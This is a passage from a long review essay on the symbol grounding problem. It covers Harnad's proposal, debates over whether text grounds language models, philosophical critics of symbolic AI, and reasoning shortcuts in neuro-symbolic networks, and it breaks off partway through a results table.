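*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a symbolic program is in much the same position. Its symbols have meaning, but that meaning is "parasitic" on what is in its users' heads, like the meaning of the words in a book.

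Defenders of symbolic AI replied that a program's symbols would have meaning if the program were connected to the world in the right way. Harnad considered making that connection almost the whole problem. A camera produces an image, but something still has to pick out a horse in it.

His remedy builds symbols up from the senses in three stages:

1. An *iconic representation* is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can judge how alike two views are. It can't identify horses this way, because views of horses blend into views of other animals.
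2. A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
3. A *symbolic representation* combines the names of such categories into descriptions.

If a system has learned to recognise horses and stripes, somebody can give it a third category in writing:

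zebra = horse ∧ stripes

The system could then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Hand-written definitions are important in Harnad's scheme because they extend grounding from a few words to many others.

A system might need to learn surprisingly few words from experience. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", anyone who learns one of the two words from experience can understand both. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a published exchange with a chatbot, Harnad describes the smallest set of words, about 1,000, that can define all the others in a dictionary.

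Learned categories can also fail in a new setting. A network learns features that separate its training examples, so one trained only on horses and cows might classify a mule as a horse. A system that combines learned categories with rules can give correct answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut.

### Knowledge that a system can rebuild

Yudkowsky was more concerned with where knowledge comes from. *Truly Part of You* recommends asking of anything you know, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" If the fact that seven plus six is thirteen is deleted from a program that only stores it, someone has to enter it again, whereas a program that can add can work it out.

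This ability also helps when something changes. If you know that two plus four is six only because somebody told you, you can't work out the sum when the four becomes a five. XCON likewise couldn't derive its rule about nine-slot backplanes from the facts about regulators, so an engineer would have had to revise the rule for a new kind of box.

In an example from the essay, a person who has watched a beaver chew a log can recognise the animal later, whatever people call it, but someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" might not.

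Contact with the world and the ability to derive knowledge are separate abilities. A calculator can rebuild 7 + 6 = 13 without any connection to real sheep, and a camera system might recognise beavers without being able to work out anything about them. In a related objection, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's original post argued that a program that loses the fact that light is waves might recover it from the facts that waves produce interference patterns and that light does too. Such a program would need plenty of other facts, but no contact with light. When the world changes, contact with it helps a system detect the change, and the ability to derive knowledge helps it work out the consequences.

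### A key to an unknown script

*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) treats grounding as the practical problem of matching symbols with features of the world. Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopedia in Linear A, an ancient Cretan script that nobody can read. The encyclopedia is useless until somebody finds a short text in both Linear A and English. That text adds very little information, but it makes the whole encyclopedia readable.

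A short key is enough because the encyclopedia's author and its English-speaking reader know about the same world. For a random string of symbols of the same length, the key would have to contain all the information itself. This partly answers Newman. You can make any set of statements true of arbitrary objects, such as a spoon and the Moon, but only by listing which pairs count as related. That list gets longer with every fact, whereas "G1 means *is above*" stays the same length.

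In Armstrong's notation, the author's grounding is a map from features of the world to the author's symbols:

g: features of the world → symbols

The relations between symbols provide evidence about this map. Suppose you suspect that "snark" means fur, and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If the author's text implies that P(snark | gavagai) is close to 1, "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. If it is close to 0, a meal is more likely. If you start out considering both meanings equally likely, and you judge that a high P(snark | gavagai) is nine times as likely if "gavagai" means a rabbit, then finding a high value makes the probability of a rabbit 90%.

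But past evidence can fit two meanings equally well. Armstrong describes someone who has seen only white rabbits and for whom "gavagai" could mean either "white rabbit" or just "rabbit", with a separate belief that all rabbits are white. Both meanings lead to the same behaviour until a brown rabbit appears. It isn't a gavagai under the first meaning, but it is under the second, which makes the belief about colour wrong. Costello's two descriptions of the rowing boat likewise agreed until the number of missionaries changed.

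Armstrong would call another agent's symbol perfectly grounded if, in every possible history, your estimate of the symbol's value matched your estimate of the feature you take it to stand for:

P(symbol = n | history) = P(feature = n | history)

He considers this far too strict for practical use. Suppose the symbol is an observer's count of the people in a room. You would trust the count while the observer is in the room, but not after they leave, and a lifelike robot in poor light might mislead them even while they are there. He therefore asks what symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded.

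The Boston hospital's thyroid alert failed because the old code for amiodarone became less and less correlated with taking the drug as new patients arrived.

### Losing the thing a symbol stands for

If somebody now moves the blue block to the top of the stack, the original knowledge base remains consistent, and the program still deduces that red is above blue. Because its symbols are ungrounded, the program can detect that they no longer match the blocks only if a camera or a person supplies a new statement that contradicts the old ones.

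Monitoring the number of alerts, as some hospitals do, can help reveal a failure, but a count doesn't identify which symbol has failed. Finding that symbol isn't enough for a program to repair it. In the thyroid rule, nothing about the old code could lead a program to the new one. A pharmacist could connect them because she knew which drug both codes stood for.

Human readers can link symbols to the world so easily that they may not notice doing it. Both MYCIN and de Dombal's program depended on doctors to make this link. When doctors at different sites interpreted de Dombal's terms differently, the program received the same symbols from all of them, so it could not detect the difference.

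### Must the program itself be grounded?

One reply is that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in inference, so "above" means *above* because of the conclusions a program draws from it. This works well in mathematics. Any objects that obey the axioms for a group form a group, so a proof about groups in Mathlib doesn't need to specify which objects it concerns. For symbols that stand for blocks or drugs, Newman's and Putnam's arguments show that inferences alone allow too many possible referents. Some defenders of the view extend a symbol's role to include perception and action, but that concedes much of Harnad's position.

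Another reply is that users can provide the grounding. Harnad largely accepts this for tools. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) points out that a definition can teach you a new word if the words in it have meaning for you, even if they have none for the source, which could be a dictionary, a textbook or a language model. MYCIN could therefore give doctors useful advice without knowing what bacteria were.

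A database can also connect symbols to the world, through the instruments and people that fill it. For example, a hospital's rule about blood potassium depends on an analyser that measures real blood. This is enough grounding for many purposes, but the rule then relies on every step between the patient and the stored number.

### Does text ground a language model?

Language models are a hard case for Harnad's comparison, because a model trained only on text resembles someone with an enormous Chinese dictionary, yet it can discuss horses fluently. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on the form of language alone can't provide meaning, because meaning relates that form to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends.

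*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes two replies that rely on the history of words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that models don't learn from bare strings, because people had already used the words in the models' training text to refer to things. Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that a model can inherit a name's reference from this earlier use. People do the same when they talk about Napoleon, whom they have never met.

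Rhee accepts these arguments but thinks they leave out how a model uses what it inherits. A chain of past uses connects "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues that people's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and that training turns these patterns into numerical relations the model can use in context. He concludes that models may refer to things in a derivative way, without human understanding.

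*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière) sets two conditions for a state inside a model to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, though the information may come through a long chain of intermediaries. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because that information was useful.

Text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world and write about it. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If training preserves an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, the state's success depends on how the world is. They argue more cautiously that predicting text might sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. For example, models trained to predict legal moves in a board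 game can develop internal states that encode the positions on the board and affect the model's output.

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, instead interprets a language model's chess as completing a familiar performance, one move after another, without needing symbols that refer to pieces. The board-game experiments found internal states that track the position, which counts against this as a general explanation. But they don't show that every chess-playing model has such states, or that models track hospitals and horses equally well.

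Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Connecting a language model to a robot does not provide grounding if the model only translates commands for a separate controller. They are more interested in recent robot models trained on images, language and movements together, because that training can favour internal states that help the robot act successfully.

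Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject the idea that models are grounded even in part. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a question h, the model's output is sound if:

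P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means every claim the person gets from the model is also one that a well-informed person could get from the texts. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" fails the test. People also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded.

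Their test measures agreement with human sources, and they acknowledge that a sound answer can still be false. This matters when the world changes. If the best available texts still recommended clindamycin after *Bacteroides* had become resistant to it, a model could repeat the advice and pass the test.

Floridi and colleagues hold that cameras don't tie a system's symbols to the world, because images are also representations. They discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which matching scenes or captions helped models predict a word more than ordinary co-occurrence could explain. Disabling some of the components that carried this information made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues regard the result as a correlation between two kinds of representation. This seems too quick, since a human brain also receives signals from the eyes rather than from the objects themselves.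 Floridi and colleagues answer such comparisons by citing the richness of human experience, but they don't specify how much of it a machine would need.

Harnad agrees that language models lack grounding but objects to the word "circumvent". He calls what the models do "cheating" because they draw on a vast store of text by people whose words were grounded. He also thinks a system must act on things and learn from the results, as a child learns what to eat and what to avoid, rather than only receive information from the world. To ground a whole language, a robot would have to learn roughly the first 1,000 categories this way. But in *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that nobody understands how ChatGPT can do so much without grounding.

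Much of this dispute is about what should count as reference, since both sides accept that a text-trained model's connection to the world passes through human writing. The age of that connection also matters when the context changes. If a hospital introduces a new drug code today, the weights of a model trained last year stay the same, whether or not they refer to the drug. The model needs new evidence, such as from a search, a database or a sensor. Even a robot that learned its categories directly would have to keep revising them. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad describes every category outside logic and mathematics as approximate, because a later change or a wider sample may require different features.

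## Did the philosophical critics of symbolic AI explain these failures?

Harnad thought symbols could be useful once something connected them to the world, but other critics rejected symbolic AI more completely. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician James Lighthill did so before XCON or Cyc existed, so we can compare their predictions with what happened when knowledge bases grew or were applied in new contexts.

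The main target was an idea that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols and manipulates them by formal rules, as a computer does. Newell and Simon held that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote their explanation of the two conditions:

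- *Necessary*: any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- *Sufficient*: any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence.

The second condition is a prediction about growth, and it is very hard to refute because a defender of Cyc could still reply that 30 million rules were too few, or that its builders organised them badly.

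### Micro-worlds

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It could stack the blocks, answer questions about their present and past positions, and query impossible or ambiguous commands. MIT researchers called a restricted subject like this a micro-world. They hoped to make micro-worlds gradually more realistic and then combine them.

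Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that micro-worlds can't be combined in this way. The worlds of business and theatre are organised around people's purposes and skills, and each makes sense only against a shared background of ordinary life. Because these worlds elaborate that background, nobody can assemble it from them.

Ownership shows the difficulty. SHRDLU's user could tell it which blocks they owned, and the program attached a label to those blocks:

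owns(user, block3)

This was enough to answer "Do I own the green block?" Suppose somebody wants to connect the blocks to a micro-world about shops. Paying for a block changes its owner, but borrowing or stealing it does not. A four-year-old who swaps her father's watch for a block probably hasn't changed the owner of either. Connecting the two micro-worlds requires facts about promises, theft, children and parents that neither contains.

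Dreyfus and Dreyfus also rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the way people divide a situation into elements depends on what they are trying to do. Wallis describes a study by Soviet psychologists that illustrates this. An experimenter showed a peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and suggested that three of them were tools. The peasant agreed, but said they would still need the wood to build anything. An ontology with a class for tools would fit the experimenter's grouping but not the peasant's, which was based on the job.

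Winograd lost faith in extending SHRDLU and began teaching computer science students the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus's main inspiration. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores imagine someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but can't find it because it is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is useless to someone who is thirsty, though it would be sensible if the person were worried about damp. Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should build software to support people's work and conversations instead of trying to make computers understand language.

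Cyc is the best test of Dreyfus's argument about growth. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky hoped common sense would require only a few hundred thousand facts. Cyc eventually had roughly a hundred times as many, and people were still adding more. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had compared Minsky's project to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's. Husserl spent 25 years trying to describe how people understand everyday objects and came to call it an "infinite task". Cyc's history fits the comparison, though it can't prove that the task is infinite.

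The critics made an exception for subjects such as theoretical physics, which abstract laws can describe even if physicists also need skills that nobody can write down. That exception fits the success of Mathlib. It fits DXplain and SNOMED CT less well, because both have lasted for decades even though medicine has no complete theory. But neither has to grow into a model of ordinary life, since doctors supply the background knowledge.

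Dreyfus's claims about expertise were too strong. He held that experts rely on knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, and that rules can't capture this knowledge. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) concludes that the symbolic approach can't even produce expert systems as good as experts, but MYCIN had already matched specialists in its narrow field. Ripple-down rules also come close to Dreyfus's description of expertise, because pathologists enter their knowledge one case and one exception at a time. Those systems grew to thousands of rules, though a pathologist still had to recognise each mistake.

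In 2000, Gaines looked back at the expert systems boom in *Knowledge Science and Technology* and described a less famous success. The drug company Eli Lilly built a system to monitor its fermentation tanks. It reliably reached the same conclusions as Phil, the employee who had done the job, and saved him 40 hours a month. It paged Phil or an assistant whenever it found a problem or a tank whose state was unclear. McCarthy complained that expert systems usually failed to recognise their limits, but this one could recognise at least some doubtful cases.

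Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus, in his early work, had called programs impossible when a beginner could write them. Dreyfus's general diagnosis has held up better than his claims about what particular kinds of program could never do.

### The combinatorial explosion

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with a survey that Lighthill spent two months on. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him to write it because he came from outside the field. He thought AI researchers had failed to appreciate the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in possible combinations of items as a knowledge base grows.

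For example, suppose a program has to find three facts that together imply an answer. With n facts, the number of possible sets of three is:

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

A hundred facts can form 161,700 sets of three, and a thousand can form about 166 million, roughly a thousand times as many. Lighthill admired SHRDLU but noted that it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation, even about its tiny subject. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending SHRDLU's methods to a much wider subject.

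In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1974) replied to Lighthill that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He thought Lighthill had missed the harder problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all.

McCarthy also objected to Lighthill's praise for automatic aircraft landing, which worked very well without AI. It worked because radio signals gave the plane's exact position relative to a straight runway that somebody guaranteed was clear. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would be a different problem. Hand-written rules can also depend on conditions that somebody has to maintain. The Boston hospital's thyroid alert relied on a drug code staying the same, but nobody made sure it did.

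The explosion did affect Cyc, whose team got round it with specialised reasoners, which are heuristics in McCarthy's sense. But it explains few of the other failures. Adding rules hardly slowed XCON, and the Boston alerts failed even though they required no difficult search. Some failures also had commercial causes. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it did little for the doctor's productivity.

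Lighthill's more specific judgements had mixed results:

| Lighthill's judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Programs succeed when they contain a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject | Right about the expert systems of the next decade |
| No general system will learn effectively over a large knowledge base before 2000 | Right: Cyc was still growing by hand |
| Machine translation is unlikely to become versatile enough to sell | Wrong: Gaines was using a free online translator by 2000 |
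| Recognising handwriting appears completely out of reach | Wrong: neural networks were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s |

Lighthill had never denied that narrow programs full of human knowledge could work, yet Gaines recalls that in the mid-1980s many people thought the success of expert systems had refuted both him and Dreyfus. A 1985 market projection had sales of these systems growing elevenfold by 1990. Lighthill's main error was to underestimate learning, which he considered feasible in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

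McCarthy misjudged learning as well. He wrote that statistical decision theory had turned out to have little relevance to AI. He also thought master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns of play, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by searching very fast on special hardware. Computing power can overcome much of the combinatorial explosion in a game whose rules never change.

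### Robots without a central model

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected to the descriptions that symbolic programs start from. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas by moving a box and climbing on it. The program might receive:

on(box, floor)

above(bananas, box)

Whoever wrote this description has already decided that positions matter and the colour of the bananas does not. If the task changes to checking whether the bananas are rotten, the description is useless, although every statement in it is true. Brooks added in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that selecting the relevant features is the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers were doing it by hand before their programs started.

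The record strongly supports him. Amarel did the common-sense reasoning about the river himself before he wrote down three digits. DXplain also relied on people to identify each patient's findings and translate them into its vocabulary.

Brooks's own approach was to connect sensing directly to action. He held that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory that collected empty soda cans from people's desks, worked roughly like this:

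1. A laser system finds something shaped like a can and steers the robot until the arm is in line with it.
2. The laser system sends no message to the arm. The arm's controllers detect that the wheels have stopped, and start searching for the can.
3. The hand closes whenever something breaks an infrared beam between its fingers.
4. Once the hand has grasped something, the arm pulls back.

If a person puts a can between Herbert's fingers, steps 3 and 4 still work. Herbert stores no expectation about where the can came from, so nothing in the program becomes out of date.

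These robots also seemed easy to extend. The builders of Genghis, a six-legged walker, started with standing and walking, then added abilities for rough ground, obstacles and following people. They added each ability as a new piece of network and never changed the pieces that already worked. McCarthy wanted to extend systems in a very similar way, by adding sentences. But Brooks listed as an unsolved problem how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, whereas XCON's first prototype had 250 rules.

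Simon and Alonso Vera defended the symbolic approach in a paper arguing that the supposedly non-symbolic robots are thoroughly symbolic, and that where they are limited, they have "doubtful prospects for extension to complex tasks". Toto, another of Brooks's robots, gives some support to the first claim. It built a map by assigning a small process to each landmark and linking the processes for neighbouring places. Brooks stressed that these were active processes and not entries in a central store, but they still stood for walls and corridors.

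Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepts that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but holds that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. The thyroid alert would be beyond that limit, because a doctor can't tell by looking at a patient whether he has taken amiodarone for a year or had a thyroid test since last winter. Somebody has to store those facts, and they can become out of date.

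### Doubts about logic and about Cyc

Drew McDermott was a critic from inside the field. Reichgelt (1987) lists him, with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, among the researchers who had taken the logical approach. Hayes had proposed writing down people's everyday knowledge of the physical world as a large set of axioms and leaving the programs that would use it until later.

In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott argued that this order of work makes sense only if most reasoning is deduction. In that case, logic determines what follows from the axioms, whichever program derives it. But much reasoning takes another form. Consider McCarthy's example about collisions:

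collide(x, y) → noise

From the axiom that collisions make noise, a program can deduce a noise from a collision but not a collision from a noise, because a radio or a dog could have made the noise. People constantly reason from effects to causes, as doctors do when they diagnose a disease from its symptoms. The axiom doesn't determine which explanation is best, so nobody can tell whether a set of axioms is good enough for diagnosis without also working out how a program will use them. Nonmonotonic logic had seemed to offer a solution until McDermott and Hanks found the Yale shooting problem.

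Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, was less convinced. He first wanted to know what "logicism" meant, and joked about disillusioned Communists who turn against the cause more fiercely than born conservatives. McCarthy, in his private *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), agreed that Hayes was on the wrong track, but for a different reason. Hayes described everything in terms of regions of space and time, which McCarthy thought made most common-sense reasoning needlessly complicated. McCarthy admitted that it wasn't obvious how to build a better general framework.

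McDermott's argument implies that people can't write knowledge independently of the program that will use it. MYCIN's certainty factors confirmed this, and Cyc needed hand-written reasoners as well as its assertions.

The separation works much better where the reasoning really is deduction. In SNOMED CT, people write the definitions and a classifier derives the consequences, and Mathlib survived a change of language. Levesque and Brachman's work on restricted languages supports this more limited defence of logic.

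In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for Cyc went straight from sweeping hypotheses to engineering details without an adequate account of meaning. He thought a statement's meaning depends on who uses it, in what circumstances and for what purpose, and that much of this context is never written down. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the way to settle such questions was to build the program and see what happened.

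Cyc's development partly supported Smith's objection, because its team had to divide its assertions into microtheories. The objection still applies to any assumption that a microtheory leaves out, such as the assumption in the heart surgery example that people's chests are closed.

### Language models without bodies

The success of language models is good evidence for what Dreyfus said about explicit rules. The models learned common sense from an enormous number of examples rather than from hand-written rules, much as he thought a child gets a feel for liquids by playing with them for years. They have passed tests including the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is modelled on a sentence in Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU.

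Whether language models refute Newell and Simon depends on what counts as a symbol. In the broadest sense, a language model is a physical symbol system, because it runs on a digital computer and processes numbered pieces of text. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reject that reading because it confuses the meaningless zeros and ones in any computer with symbols that stand for things. On the narrower reading, language models are strong evidence that intelligent behaviour does not require symbols and rules that people can read. The models could still contain something similar that they learned, like the internal states that track the positions in a board game.

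Dreyfus and Dreyfus were less accurate about what neural networks would need. They suspected that a network could generalise as people do only if it had humanlike needs, emotions and a humanlike body. Language models have no such body, yet they can discuss liquids, shops and borrowed blocks sensibly.

This is a bigger problem for Brooks, who dismissed typed input and output because they were not physically grounded. He pointed out that evolution took more than three billion years to get from single cells to apes, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and expert knowledge are "rather simple" once a creature can move around and react. AI developed in a different order, and Claude produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without first learning to do either.

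Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, and proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for such agents. This was closer to what happened, since agents based on language models now work in those environments.

Wallis defends embodiment by redefining it as a relation between an agent and its surroundings. A language model's surroundings are social. On this view, a model that recommends glue on pizza has learned the practice of convincing people but not the practice of cooking. This preserves Dreyfus's emphasis on shared human practices. But if a system can take part in a practice just by learning from text, the theory no longer predicts that a system without a body will fail.

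Dreyfus and Dreyfus also warned that a network, like Armstrong's observer who had seen only white rabbits, may learn a different category from the one its designer intended, and that only a new kind of case will reveal the difference. This warning still applies when the context changes. A network trained on the Boston hospital's records before November 2009 could have learned that code 40 calls for a thyroid test. It would then have missed the same patients that the hand-written rule missed.

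## Does joining hand-written knowledge to neural networks make it robust?

A self-driving car can apply a hand-written rule about pedestrians only after something turns the camera's picture into the symbol "pedestrian". Neural networks are good at recognising things in pictures, but nothing in an ordinary network guarantees that its decisions obey traffic law. Neuro-symbolic systems combine networks with hand-written rules, much as Harnad proposed in 1990. A network learns to recognise basic categories, and the system uses the rules to reason about them.

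Joining hand-written rules to a neural network could spare people the work of translating each case into symbols, as they had to for DXplain. But it makes the rules reliable in new settings only if the network attaches each symbol to the right thing, and the usual training doesn't ensure that.

### From a picture to a decision

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the usual design with a simplified driving task. A neural network called the concept extractor takes a picture from a dashboard camera and gives each symbol a probability. A second part, the inference layer, applies the hand-written rules to those symbols. The rule here is:

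pedestrian ∨ red light ↔ stop

Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. In general:

P(answer | picture) = the sum of P(symbols | picture) over every combination of symbols that gives this answer under the rules

Each training example pairs a picture with the correct action, and training adjusts the network when the system gets the action wrong. Developers rarely label the pedestrians and lights too, because that is expensive. So the network has to learn what "pedestrian" stands for from the actions alone.

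Systems differ in how strictly they apply the rules. DeepProbLog computes the sum above and gives zero probability to any answer that breaks the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The Semantic Loss penalises a network for breaking the rules only during training, so the network may still break them on new data.

In a strict system such as DeepProbLog, the decision always follows from the reported symbols and the rules. Developers also hope to reuse the network with different rules and to explain a decision by listing the symbols behind it. Both uses work only if the symbols mean what their names suggest.

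### A network that swaps 0 and 1

Suppose a network reads two handwritten binary digits, and a hand-written rule determines whether they differ. The developers train the network only on whether the final answer is right. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers are perfect. Another team then takes the same network and combines it with the rule "both digits are 1":

| Actual digits | What the network reports | "They differ" | "Both are 1" |
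|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes (right) | no (right) |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes (right) | no (right) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no (right) | no (wrong) |

Two of the four answers are now wrong, although both rules are correct and the network hasn't changed. This is called a reasoning shortcut. More training data would not have revealed the mistake, because the table already covers every pair of digits. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change whether two digits differ, so this is a very small case of Putnam's permutation argument.

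### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true symbols for an input, such as (0, 1), and let α(g) be the symbols that the network reports. Let β be the answer that the rules give for a set of symbols. A shortcut is any α that gets at least one set of symbols wrong but still satisfies:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the maps that satisfy this condition. One of them is the correct reading and the rest are shortcuts. The count is simple if the network can learn any map and the training data include every combination of symbols. If n combinations lead to a particular answer, the network can read each of them as any of the n and still give that answer, so there are nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these numbers for all the answers, and subtracting one for the correct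 reading, gives the number of shortcuts.

For the two binary digits, two combinations give "same" and two give "different":

2² × 2² − 1 = 15

Of the 15, one gives (0, 0) for every equal pair and (0, 1) for every unequal pair. In that case the network itself determines whether the two are equal, and the rule only repeats the result.

If the same network has to read each digit separately, far fewer possibilities remain. It can read both digits correctly, read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two make every pair look equal, so swapping 0 and 1 is the only shortcut left.

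| Task | Shortcuts if the network reads the whole input at once | Shortcuts if it reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| Do two binary digits differ? | 15 | 1 |
| Do three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s? | 65,535 | 0 |
| What is the sum of two decimal digits? | a number with 79 digits | 0 |

A third binary digit rules out the swap, because exchanging 0 and 1 in all three places turns an odd number of 1s into an even number. For the sums, pairs of equal digits rule out misreadings, because a network that reads both digits the same way and answers 8 must have read each one as 4.

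Marconato and colleagues describe a quick test, devised by Wang and colleagues in 2023, for systems that read items separately. You put the same symbol in every position and check that different symbols give different answers. Addition passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on give different sums. A task that asks whether two symbols differ fails, because the answer is "no" for both 0, 0 and 1, 1.

When a task passes, the share of symbols that the network gets wrong falls with the share of wrong answers, but much more slowly. With k items, the upper limit on the symbol error is proportional to the answer error raised to the power 1/k. For two digits, an answer error of 1% therefore guarantees only that the symbol error is at most √0.01, or 10%, times some constant.

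### What networks learn in practice

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts in practice. They trained networks on the task with three binary digits and on the sums until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each type. All the models for the binary task had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of those for the sums, depending on the type of system. When the researchers made the networks read each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

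Both tasks included every combination of digits. In a harder version of the sums, the training data combined even digits only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. The even digits appeared in these sums:

0 + 6 = 6

2 + 8 = 10

4 + 6 = 10

4 + 8 = 12

A network can get all four sums right by reading 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. It then computes 5 + 1, 7 + 3, 9 + 1 and 9 + 3, and every digit is wrong. Six ways of reading the even digits fit these sums (the paper counts seven), and only one of them is correct.

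Once a network reads 4 correctly, though, the sums determine the other even digits, and reading 9 correctly determines the other odd ones. In theory, labels for just these two digits should be enough. The researchers tried this and two remedies that need no labels. One is reconstruction, which trains a second network to redraw the picture from the symbols and so discourages the original network from giving two different digits the same symbol. The other is an entropy term, which rewards the original network for using all the symbols about equally often.

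They scored the symbols with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts both missed cases and false alarms. All the networks read each digit separately:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
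| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the same systems scored 85 to 99 for their answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have seen little wrong. The labels that should have been enough in theory had almost no effect on their own in two of the three systems. The theory describes networks that fit all their training data perfectly, but real training can produce a worse fit. The remedies also lowered the answer score of Logic Tensor Networks, from 98 to 82 with entropy and to 76 with reconstruction.

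Adding a second task worked much better. In another experiment the training pairs were only 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums allow a network to read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4:

1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4

A network that reads 0 and 2 as 1 and 1 gets their sum right but their product wrong, since 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. Networks that learned only addition scored about 0 for their symbols, and those that learned only multiplication scored 38 to 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98.

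More rules made XCON harder to maintain, but here an extra rule helps because it excludes wrong meanings for the symbols, just as the yellow block excluded the map. However, a suitable second task is hard to find. Marconato and colleagues show that adding the question "Is the first digit larger?" can exclude one shortcut but leave another. They also point out that developers can't edit the rule of addition to make it less ambiguous.

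### Pedestrians and red lights

Driving is harder because a street scene doesn't divide neatly into separate digits. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 symbols, such as "red light" and "person", and four actions. By their formula, the number of possible shortcuts has more than 900 digits. The F1 scores were:

| Training | Actions | Symbols |
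|---|---|---|
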